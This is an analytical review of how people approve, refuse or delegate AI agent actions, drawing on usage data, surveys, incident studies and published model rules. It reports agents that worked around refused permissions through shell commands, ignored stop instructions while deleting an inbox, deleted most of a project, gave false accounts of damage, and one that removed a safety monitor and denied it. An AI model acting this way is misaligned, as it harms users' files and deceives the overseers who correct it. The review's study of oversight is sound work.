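In February 2026, Anthropic reported that experienced Claude Code users were more likely than new users to let it run without any manual approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings, and Anthropic had not yet released its automated reviewer.

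Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as growing trust, but the average could also rise without anyone changing their habits. Suppose a third of new users skip approvals in 40% of their sessions and keep using the product, while the rest skip them in 10% and soon quit. The average starts at 20% and climbs to 40% as the second group leaves. The data covered only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was averaging about five a day, and such heavy users may have skipped approvals more often from the start.

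Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is everything the agent does between a user's message and its next stop.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but a user who refuses an action at a prompt doesn't need to interrupt it, so part of the increase may come from experienced users interrupting actions they would otherwise have refused at a prompt.

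Interruptions are also a poor measure of safety. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 of them and found that users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. None of the published categories concerns stopping a dangerous action.

For agents that customers built on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when there was none. Some decline is unsurprising, since approving every step becomes less practical as a task gets longer. Anthropic's post gives no separate rate of human involvement for the 0.8% of calls that appeared irreversible, although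 a person's approval matters most for those calls.

### When the agent stops itself

Claude Code stopped itself more often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops) than to seek approval before acting (11%). On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it.

*SWE-chat* reports the opposite pattern. In its Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only 3.0–3.2% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5–5.2%. The developers had chosen to publish logs of their open-source work, so they may not be typical. The data run to September 2026, by which time many people were using auto mode, which encourages Claude to continue without asking. The two studies may also count questions differently, so it is unclear whether the agent or the user stops the work more often.

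Users in *SWE-chat* mostly corrected the agent after it had finished. They rejected its work, corrected it or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted. Correcting the agent afterwards works well for code, which it can rewrite, but it won't get a traveller's money back for a non-refundable ticket.

User pushback also doesn't catch every problem. Code written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for code written by people and agents together, although users pushed back about equally often in both. The two groups may have been working on different kinds of projects, which could explain part of the gap.

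People also keep more control over the goal than over the details. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and used a model to attribute each meaningful decision to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Each user prompt led to about ten actions on average, and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. A confirmation prompt for a command therefore usually concerns a kind of decision the user has already left to the agent.

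### Approving 97% of prompts but rejecting 39% of plans

In August, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and argued that many must be clicking reflexively. The rate alone can't show this, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of what Claude proposed was fine. As with browser warnings, the rate also doesn't show whether people refused the right prompts.

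A change in the rate is equally hard to interpret. The newsletter Resilient Cyber had earlier cited an approval rate of 93%. A rise to 97% could reflect growing user fatigue, but it could also reflect better models that give users less reason to refuse.

The comparison with plans is stronger evidence because it concerns the same product and many of the same people. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they don't simply accept whatever appears on the screen. If they approved individual prompts because they liked nearly everything Claude wanted to do, they should reject fewer plans. Something about individual prompts makes people object less.

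Users may object to plans more often than to single prompts because a plan combines many decisions and so contains more to object to. Suppose a plan has 16 decisions and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, the same as for a prompt. The chance of at least one objection is then 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%, even if the user pays equal attention to both. The best evidence of inattention therefore remains Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands.

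### Ways around the prompts

The 97% also leaves out everyone who had stopped seeing prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command (a text instruction to the computer). The 62% is a looser measure, since a single click months ago counts as much as a daily habit, and the command may have been harmless.

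Standing rules can have nearly the same effect as switching off the checks. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad. If these are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule allowed almost anything.

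Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit among OpenAI staff, a sizable minority of whom allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that started another copy of Codex with its checks turned off.

These rules look very different from those in Yan's experiment, where people mostly chose "ask". Yan's participants set their rules before they saw any prompts, while programmers often write theirs after many interruptions, to stop the prompts.

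A product's design can also make the choice for users. In *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a thread on the support forum of the coding agent Cursor, a user complained that the approval setting kept changing. Someone explained in reply that the approval card included a ticked box for turning on automated review, so anyone who clicked "Run" without unticking it changed the setting. A count of Cursor users with automated review turned on would therefore include people who never meant to turn it on.

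### What people still approve themselves

Some users of automated review still make certain decisions themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports interviews with engineers at three companies that use Claude Code's auto mode. Kai Zhou of Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs three or four sessions in parallel but checks each code review that Claude writes for a colleague before it is sent. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman of Gusto, a payroll and software company, leaves auto mode when working on live systems and checks each action by hand.

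Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, so they aren't evidence of how common such habits are. But all three decided what to approve based on the possible consequences. They stopped approving routine commands but still approved actions that could embarrass them with a colleague or break something other people rely on.

Gusto also found a refusal by the automated reviewer in about 10% of session transcripts. The company takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but some of those refusals may have been false alarms.

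### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's most direct evidence from real use compares manual approval with automated review. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database.

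Harm of at least that severity, which the user had not explicitly requested, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. The rate was lower with automated review at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on which sessions the system flags. In the following example, only the two percentages are real.

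| | Manual approval | Automated review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |
| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.072% |

Here automated review looks much safer among flagged sessions but is slightly worse overall, because the system flagged more harmless sessions that used automated review. This could happen if those sessions ran longer and contained more for the system to flag. If the system instead flagged fewer harmless sessions with automated review, its true advantage would be larger than the published one. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind the system flagged.

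Using a model as the grader may also favour the automated reviewer. The reviewer's typical mistake is to treat a vague instruction as consent. If the grader makes the same mistake, it will classify the resulting harm as something the user requested and leave the case out of the 2.4%. People who approve a bad command without reading it make a different mistake, which the grader may recognise more easily.

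The users and their work differed too. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) dates the preview to March and general release to July, so the people using it in May and June were early adopters. If many of them returned to manual approval for live systems, as Kunsman does, the manual sessions would include more of the work that could cause serious damage, and would have a higher rate of harm even if both checks were equally good.

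The result agrees with the experiment on planted commands, where the reviewer caught far more than people did. But it can't show that automated review cuts serious harm by more than half. Anthropic could have tested this better by changing the default for a random half of its users and comparing all sessions from the two groups.

### What approval prompts show

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 agent products as of April 2026, mainly from public documentation. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let someone limit what the agent could access, and 14 let someone write rules for it. The approval prompts varied widely in what they showed.

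| What the user sees | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| A request to allow the action, with almost no context | ChatGPT's connections to outside services; Manus |
| The exact command | Claude Code |
| The command and an explanation of the risk | Gemini CLI, when it requests wider permissions |
| The lines of a file that would change | Claude Code, for edits; Devin, for finished code |
| A plan | Devin |
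| A summary that expands to show details | GitHub Copilot's agent mode |

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved fewer unsafe actions when the prompts showed more information. Wang and colleagues found that products mostly reserve more informative displays for plans and file changes. Prompts for single commands are the most common and usually show the least information.

The most common way to limit fatigue was to remember an "always allow" click. Each click widens what the agent may do, and Wang and colleagues found only two products that offered a way to narrow it again. How much each click allows also matters. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how one of them, OpenCode, limits an "always allow" rule to one kind of command, so permission to save changes with "git commit" doesn't include permission to publish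 them with "git push". But by default, OpenCode allows most actions inside the project folder without asking.

Companies have also reduced prompts with sandboxes and automated reviewers, and report large effects.

| Change | Reported effect |
| --- | --- |
| Sandbox in Cursor | Agents stop 40% less often |
| Sandbox in Claude Code | 84% fewer prompts |
| Automated reviewer in Claude Code | Nine times as long between interruptions |
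| Automated reviewer in Codex | About 200 times fewer stops for approval |

The figures from Cursor, Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't be read as a ranking, because the companies counted different kinds of stops and Codex already had a sandbox when OpenAI measured the effect of its reviewer. The figures also don't show how many bad actions got through. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* combines the methods. It applies standing rules first, then the sandbox, and sends only the remaining actions to a reviewer.

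Wang and colleagues argued that people must stay involved, partly because none of the 21 products relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. That reason is out of date because Anthropic and OpenAI now offer models that do this, and Anthropic has made its own the default. Their other argument still holds, because a request often leaves out something only the user knows, and Yang and colleagues found that a better model can't reliably recover it.

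### Constant prompts or an opaque reviewer

Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents with 21 research proposals for letting users set permissions. The proposals had three main aims: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement by ordinary software instead of a model's judgment. Each addressed at least one aim, but none fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

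The commercial agents were better at letting users change their minds, though with exceptions. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, the researchers found no way within the app to revoke access to a folder once the user had granted it. New sessions started without that access, but an old session still had it when reopened.

Their main criticism is that the products push users towards one of two extremes, either answering frequent prompts or handing the decisions to an automated reviewer whose reasoning they can't see and may not be able to control. In Codex, for example, turning on the reviewer applied it to every tool in the session, so a user couldn't have it check web searches while approving emails personally. GitHub (2026) describes a similar choice for its Copilot agent, with a default level, one that bypasses approvals, and an "Autopilot" level at which agents approve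 their own actions.

Zhang and Wang's survey of 18 web agents, which Michael and Roesner summarise, found that permissions were too coarse, that options to revoke them were missing or misleading, and that the permission that took effect could be broader than the one the user selected. Someone who allowed an agent to read one hotel confirmation might therefore have given it access to the whole inbox.

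### Little data from outside software

Anthropic appears to be the only company that has published how often its users approve, refuse or interrupt an agent's actions. OpenAI's figures cover its own employees and count refusals by the automated reviewer, not by people. Cursor reports how often its agents stop, but not what users do next.

Less is known about approvals outside software development. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Anthropic did not publish separate approval rates for those fields. There also seem to be no public figures on how often people approve the purchases, bookings or emails that an agent proposes.

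Agents are spreading into office work. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reported more than five million weekly Codex users, with data analysis and research among the fastest-growing uses for knowledge workers. Anthropic has extended automated review to most of its Claude apps, but says the safety data it published with the new default apply specifically to Claude Code.

Programmers' habit of letting an agent work and correcting it later may not carry over to other fields. This is reasonable in coding because they can run tests, compare versions and undo most changes. Anthropic notes that the shift away from step-by-step approval may be slower, or take a different form, in fields where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it. A contract or medical summary may look fine to the person who asked for it and still contain a serious mistake, and the usage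 data don't show how often people would notice.

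## Surveys, interviews and incident reports

Usage data show that a programmer approved a command but not why. To find out, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then used the recurring answers to design a survey of 115 people. They put the questions about permission only to the 107 who had noticed an agent asking for it.

### What makes programmers say yes or no

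| Response | Request or circumstance | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More likely to allow | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| | The agent runs in an isolated environment | 82.2% |
| | The access has clear limits | 81.3% |
| | They trust the tool or its maker | 57.0% |
| | Safeguards limit risky actions | 55.1% |
| Less likely to allow | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| | The request doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
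| Would never allow | Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| | Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| | Full administrator rights | 56.1% |
| | Deleting files | 23.4% |

Users can answer the same permission request differently depending on where the agent runs and what they asked it to do. When an agent requested permission to delete a file, one interviewee would ask why, and preferred to delete it by hand if there was a good reason. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action can be undone.

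About 70% of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. A third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. These answers may overstate how careful people are, since the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused so few dangerous commands. Of the full 115 respondents, 73.0% said they fully understood what agents do, while 62.6% said they sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed, so at least a third said both.

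Many respondents combine several kinds of oversight. About half (50.5%) set limits beforehand, 69.2% interrupt or redirect the agent while it works, and 52.3% check the result afterwards. But 40.2% sometimes let it run with little monitoring. Most (70.1%) watch more closely when the work is important or risky, and 31.8% relax once the agent has proved reliable. Deadlines also affect how much people check. An interviewee with three hours to deliver something said they would read nothing, test the result later and ship it.

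Deadline pressure is one reason why repeated approval may not express a preference. In terms of the working rule, a deadline makes a prompt more burdensome to read but doesn't reduce the harm from a bad action. An approval given in a rush on Friday afternoon is weak evidence of what the same person would want on Monday. Habit has a similar effect. A third of respondents had become less careful over time, and one interviewee stopped caring because the requests all looked alike.

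When Salerno and colleagues asked what would help, 57.9% of respondents wanted a lasting log of the agent's actions and 56.1% wanted finer control over what it could access. Finer control seems more promising, because respondents might not read a log. Already, 42.1% skip some of the agent's displayed reasoning because they lack the time or energy, or because there is too much of it.

The respondents came from the researchers' contacts, LinkedIn, Reddit and similar places, so people with strong opinions about permissions are probably overrepresented.

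### Which tasks people want to keep

Other workers also want to hand over some tasks and keep others. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations on 844 tasks they did themselves. Workers rated, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely), how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of all tasks, but for only 17.1% of those in arts, design and media. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

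The researchers also asked workers and AI experts how much human involvement each task needed. Workers wanted more than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks, the same amount on 26.9%, and less on about a quarter. Agents can do much more alone now than when the experts gave their ratings in early 2025, so the gap has probably grown unless workers have changed their minds.

These answers reflect more than a wish for control. Workers were somewhat less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed or tasks whose automation might put them out of work. Someone who fears losing their job has a reason to want people involved even if the agent would do the work perfectly.

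Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults a similar question about everyday life. Each person judged one task from each of nine areas. People were most willing to delegate travel and communication, and least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support, where 31.8% of answers were "none" and 10.0% were "the entire amount". For personal finance, 18.7% wanted no automation and 17.0% wanted the whole task automated, so a single default for how often a finance agent asks for confirmation would suit many people badly.

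Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much people would delegate. Privacy concerns didn't predict delegation once the researchers had accounted for trust and other factors. People who worried that life would become less fulfilling wanted to delegate slightly less.

In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, a quarter of the answers about communication asked for complete automation, but 58.9% of the programmers in Salerno and colleagues' survey would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. Wheeler and colleagues asked about the work, while Salerno and colleagues asked about the access it requires. Some people may want an assistant to answer their email but refuse when it asks for access to their inbox.

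Participants also described in their own words how they wanted the AI to do each task. One wanted it to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues emphasise this wish to keep the final say. However, participants explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override in only 8.8% of usable answers, while they asked the AI to carry out the task in 48.0%. The 8.8% is probably an underestimate of how many want that right, because nobody asked directly about approval and some people may take it for granted. The participants were also unusually comfortable with AI, and 61.9% had a positive view of it.

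### What an agent may buy without asking

Shopping surveys bear more directly on when an agent should ask. *Shopping with AI* (Wilson, 2026) reports a survey by the polling company Ipsos of 7,954 people in 15 countries who had heard of AI tools. Nine percent had let AI buy things automatically, another 24% would consider it, and 52% would not. In a separate Ipsos poll, 15% of Americans said they would give AI full autonomy over purchases.

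Other surveys of Americans produced very different results. The table compares Wilson's figure with those reported by Gartner (2026), ConsumerAffairs (2026), YouGov and Retail Dive.

| Reported by | What respondents would accept | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ConsumerAffairs | AI buys something without approval of the individual transaction | 69% |
| YouGov | An agent makes purchases for them (very or somewhat likely) | 42% |
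| Retail Dive | Purchases within $250 that they can return within seven days (millennials only) | 42% |
| Retail Dive | The same without the right to return (millennials only) | About a third |
| Wilson | Full autonomy over purchases | 15% |
| Gartner | AI makes the purchase decision, in the most accepted product categories | 11% |

Most of this spread probably comes from how the questions were worded. Someone can be willing to let an agent reorder their usual detergent without approving the transaction, yet refuse to let AI make the purchase decision, because they chose the detergent themselves years ago. In the Ipsos poll, 62% wanted AI to keep to brands they already bought or a list they provided, which is in effect a standing rule. The right to return a purchase also made a difference, as the theory of when to ask predicts.

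Ipsos reported spending limits for 557 Americans who would let AI buy depending on the product and price: 22% chose under $10, 26% chose $10–49, 23% chose $50–99, 16% chose $100–249 and 8% chose $250 or more. These shares add up to 95%, so each person probably named one maximum. If so, 48% set a limit below $50 and another 47% would allow a $50 purchase. Wilson's conclusion that 48% would allow purchases under $50 is therefore probably a misreading. Even in this group, which had already accepted the general idea, few would let an agent buy a $1,140 air ticket without asking.

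More people say they are open to automatic purchasing than have used it. In China, 66% had used it or would consider it, but only 21% had used it. In Japan, France, Germany, Canada and the UK, 16–22% were open to it and 2–4% had used it. People who would consider it don't necessarily plan to use it, but some of this gap will probably close because many shops don't yet offer the option.

Programmers, unlike shoppers, seem to give agents more control than they say they want. In surveys they describe firm limits and careful reading, but users of Claude Code approve nearly every prompt and often switch the checks off. This comparison is rough because the surveys and the usage data cover different people. Effort may explain both gaps. A shopper has to set up an agent and give it a payment card before it can buy anything, while a programmer with an agent already running has to keep reading prompts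 to stay in control.

### Paying to keep control

People give up nothing when they answer a survey, so their answers can't show how much they would sacrifice to decide for themselves. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured this with money in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*.

In one experiment, participants could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or leave both choices to someone else. More effort cost more but made success more likely. Each participant stated the lowest effort from the other person at which they would delegate. At that level, deciding and delegating were equally attractive to them, and each amounted to a gamble with known odds and payoffs. Participants later priced the same two gambles as ordinary lotteries, with no decision attached. If participants cared only about money, the two prices should have been equal. On average, they valued the delegation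 lottery about 17% more, so they had been giving up roughly that much to make the decision themselves.

This gives a rough idea of v, the benefit of being asked, which the working rule left open. Buying the refundable ticket without asking was worth 8.5, and 17% of that is about 1.4. A v of 0.5 would have been enough to justify a prompt. But participants in the experiment controlled the whole decision, while a confirmation prompt only lets the user accept or reject someone else's choice, which is probably worth less. The experiment also doesn't suggest that people would value being asked to approve opening a web page, let alone being asked 300 times.

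*The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) found that participants knowingly gave up money to control their own payoffs. Overconfidence in their own ability didn't explain it. Sunstein, who defended the choice not to choose, also co-wrote this evidence that people delegate too little if only money counts.

People are reluctant to delegate decisions to other people as well as to machines. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) studied participants who could delegate hiring and forecasting decisions to an AI agent or to a person. They delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Making agents more trustworthy may therefore not stop people from wanting to be asked.

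Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, show how this preference can affect results. They had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Everyone played one game with an AI adviser that suggested offers, one with a coach that commented on the player's own offers, and one with a delegate that could act for them. The same language model powered all three. More participants preferred the adviser (44%) than the delegate (19%), but only access to the delegate significantly increased the group's total gains. People often changed or ignored good suggestions from the adviser and the coach.

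Choosing the adviser may have been less of a mistake than it looks. Some of the delegate's benefit went to other players, so an individual had less reason to use it than the group did. The game also assigned every chip a value, so players had no personal tastes that the model could get wrong. A traveller choosing a hotel does have such tastes, and some of the suggestions they reject will be ones they wouldn't have liked.

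### 290 reports of damaged and leaked files

Incident reports can show what happens when an agent with too much freedom makes a mistake, which surveys can't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents mishandling files. (In "YOLO mode", an agent runs every action without asking.) Of these reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that hadn't yet caused any known harm.

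Most reports had more than one cause. The model made a mistake in 168, the software around it failed to prevent the damage in 218, and the user's review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had arranged for actions to run without individual approval, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do. At least six reports involved both problems.

If the 80 users had kept their prompts and caught bad actions at the 13.6% rate from Anthropic's experiment, they would have stopped only about 11 of the 80 bad actions. Some might have done better with their own files at stake, but some of the commands were probably harder to recognise as dangerous.

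The count also doesn't show that automatic approval is riskier, because nobody knows how many sessions ran that way without a problem. The 80 reports make up 28% of the total, and Anthropic says that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. If that were typical of all the agents in the study, we would expect about this many reports even if switching off the checks made no difference. But the two figures cover different products and periods, so they don't show that automatic approval is safe either. We also can't use the 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex to rank the two products without knowing how much people used each one.

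The reports are also a selective sample. About 70% came from GitHub, so they mostly describe programmers' problems. In the reports that made clear when the damage was noticed, 83% of users had noticed it immediately. But people rarely report damage they haven't noticed, so the true share of hidden damage is probably higher than in these reports.

Incident reports are better evidence of what can go wrong. Among the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks, 44% involved writing to files, 39% deletion and 17% leaked secrets. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user could recover, 31% of cases were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort and 40% caused some permanent loss. Where the agent's reaction was known, in 68% of cases it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account of events.

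### Would a prompt have helped?

Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. She was watching closely enough to object, so a confirmation prompt would probably have saved her email if the software had held back each deletion until she answered. But her instruction was only text in the model's input, which the model could fail to follow. In 56 of the 290 reports, the agent broke an explicit instruction, sometimes because the software had dropped it while shortening a long session.

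It would have been best to prompt the user once, before the first deletion, with the number of messages the agent planned to delete and an option to archive them instead.

In another case from the study by Zhong and colleagues, a user sensibly asked the coding agent Cursor to clear up duplicate files, and switched off its deletion protection so that it could. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. If there had been more prompts of the same kind, the user would probably have switched those off too. A permission that expired after the clean-up might have worked better, along with a single prompt if the agent tried to delete an unusually large share of the files.

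Refusing a request doesn't always stop an agent from doing what the user refused. A programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues was using Codex in a mode that should have asked for permission, and refused several requests. After a while, the agent stopped asking but kept working. It may have found a legitimate alternative, but the programmer couldn't tell and felt that it had worked around the refusals. An ordinary prompt doesn't let the user specify whether a refusal means "don't run this command" or "don't do this by any method". Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports in which shell commands got around restrictions on an agent's other tools, for example by reading a file that the file-reading tool had refused to open. A user who wants to keep an agent out of a password file needs a rule that blocks access to the file whatever command the agent uses.

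An agent can make unwanted changes without exceeding its permissions. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. The agent didn't need to ask for confirmation, because the user had already allowed access to everything in the workspace. Limiting access to the one project would have prevented the problem without adding more prompts.

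The hardest cases are those where a person sees the harmful step but has no reason to object. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Zhong and colleagues also describe an agent that tried to delete a file named "~". On many computers that symbol stands for the user's home directory, so the command deleted that directory instead. A careful programmer might have spotted the missing quotation marks, but almost anyone would have refused if the prompt had been worded "Delete your entire home directory?"

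Software often can't determine a command's effects before running it. Zhong and colleagues therefore built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command changed and undo it. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and needed less input from the user.

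The user still has to read the final list of changes. The method also covers only files, so it can't undo a sent email, a payment or the theft of a password. YoloFS therefore still asks before an agent reads files in the user's home directory, where programs often keep passwords and access keys.

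## Written rules on how much a machine may decide

AI companies write rules for their models, and lawmakers write rules for the companies. Both sets of rules show how much authority their writers think a machine should have, but they aren't evidence that the arrangement works or that the machine complies. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that a week before the latest version came out, the company reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

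### OpenAI's agreed scope

OpenAI added rules for agents in September 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* compares an agent to a consultant with a written scope of work, who may take only actions, pursue only subgoals and incur only costs that the client has agreed to.

In the October 2025 text, OpenAI says that confirming every step of a long task would often be impractical. It also favors asking less because users may get into the habit of confirming everything if the scope is so narrow that they have to confirm trivial actions. Experiments have since measured this reflexive approval.

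A scope sets limits on goals, spending, data, tools and time, and it must also state when the agent has to pause for clarification or approval. The product can set some of this in advance. For example, a programmer who has selected "auto-apply code" in a coding app has already agreed to edits in that editor. For the London trip, the agent proposes the scope, including the $4,000 limit, but only implies when it would pause. It will book if it finds an itinerary that fits, and presumably return to the user if it doesn't. The proposal leaves open whether the agent should ask before buying a non-refundable fare.

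Every scope also needs a time limit, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new one. Without explicit authorisation, the agent may not deceive anyone, acquire resources or create other agents. Any agents it creates must keep to the same scope and obey the same order to stop.

OpenAI suggests storing the scope as a record with fields such as allowed tools, latest time and maximum cost. Ordinary software can enforce some of these fields without relying on the model's judgment. For example, a payment system can refuse any charge that takes the total above $4,000, even if a web page has tricked the agent into attempting it. Software can't check whether a hotel is "near Canary Wharf" until someone specifies a maximum distance.

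The agent may not go beyond the scope even if that seems best for the user. Suppose the user is asleep and the last non-stop flight would bring the London trip to $4,050, which is $50 over the limit. The agent has to ask, and may lose the seat while it waits. Many users would have preferred it to spend the extra $50, but an agent that is allowed to make sensible exceptions will also make some bad ones, especially if it overestimates its chances of being right.

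Within the scope, OpenAI gives the agent much more freedom. The agent should assume the user wants what an average, reasonable person would want, and avoid trivial questions. The protection therefore depends on how clearly the scope is defined, and users often leave out the rule that matters. In the file-deletion tests, for example, users never mentioned who owned the files.

OpenAI's rules on side effects cover what the agent does within the scope. It should prefer actions it can undo itself to ones the user would have to undo. Before an irreversible step, it can make a backup, do a trial run, or write down what it has done and how to repair it, in case someone stops the task halfway. If the user's goals are unclear, it should minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding, which resembles the working rule for confirmation prompts. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model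 Spec* (2026) describes these as considerations to balance against finishing the task quickly and well, so the agent has to weigh them case by case.

### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It is organised around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models are taking more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new version gives the model more room to interpret what a user wants.

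Other passages limit what the model may do with its interpretation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes one about a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the user reflect, but it may not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. Tang and colleagues' ban on inferring permission follows the same principle.

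Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that a new section of OpenAI's Model Spec covers memory and other context. Under this section, the model should not turn a request made in one situation into a lasting preference unless the user asks it to. It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask.

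OpenAI's example is an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user if a payee's bank details have changed. Criminals often send false bank details to divert payments, so the agent asks when a mistake is most likely to be serious, without making the user approve routine bills.

OpenAI also lowered the authority of its rule on side effects. In the October 2025 version, it was a "root" rule, which neither users nor developers could override, but it is now a user-level rule, which both can override with an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz regrets the change but mentions an AI model's assessment that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. That seems right for a user who wants old emails deleted permanently, since they could already authorise the deletion. The change could matter more when a developer builds a product on OpenAI's models, because the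 developer's instructions outrank the user's and the user may never see them.

A related rule, which remains at root level, requires the model to treat side effects as real even if the task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. This guards against an agent deleting a real database that it mistakes for part of an exercise.

The new version also bars the model from getting around a prohibition by delegating the action or doing it indirectly. This addresses the complaint of the programmer who refused several of Codex's requests and then felt it had worked around the refusals. Another new section requires the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) also lists expanded guidance on side effects and new defaults on strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for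 themselves.

Working from a comparison of the two texts, Mowshowitz found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The changed bank details are arguably one of these obvious examples. A harder one would be a regular supplier's bill that is 30% higher than usual.

### Anthropic's judgment and Microsoft's ranking

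Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgment than on an agreed scope. Anthropic notes that waiting for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time, so it asks Claude to look for ways to avoid the delay, such as sending a question and continuing with other work, or making a choice that is clear and reversible. It also asks Claude to take special care before potentially destructive actions, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the lost time.

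Claude should ideally raise doubts before it starts a task, since abandoning one halfway can do more harm than finishing it or never starting. Anthropic compares this to a surgeon, who should decline an operation rather than stop in the middle. For the London trip, the agent should question the dates before it buys a non-refundable flight, rather than waiting until it books the hotel.

Microsoft's draft rulebook from September 2026 explicitly ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used it in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so for now the draft shows what the company intends but little about how its products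 behave.

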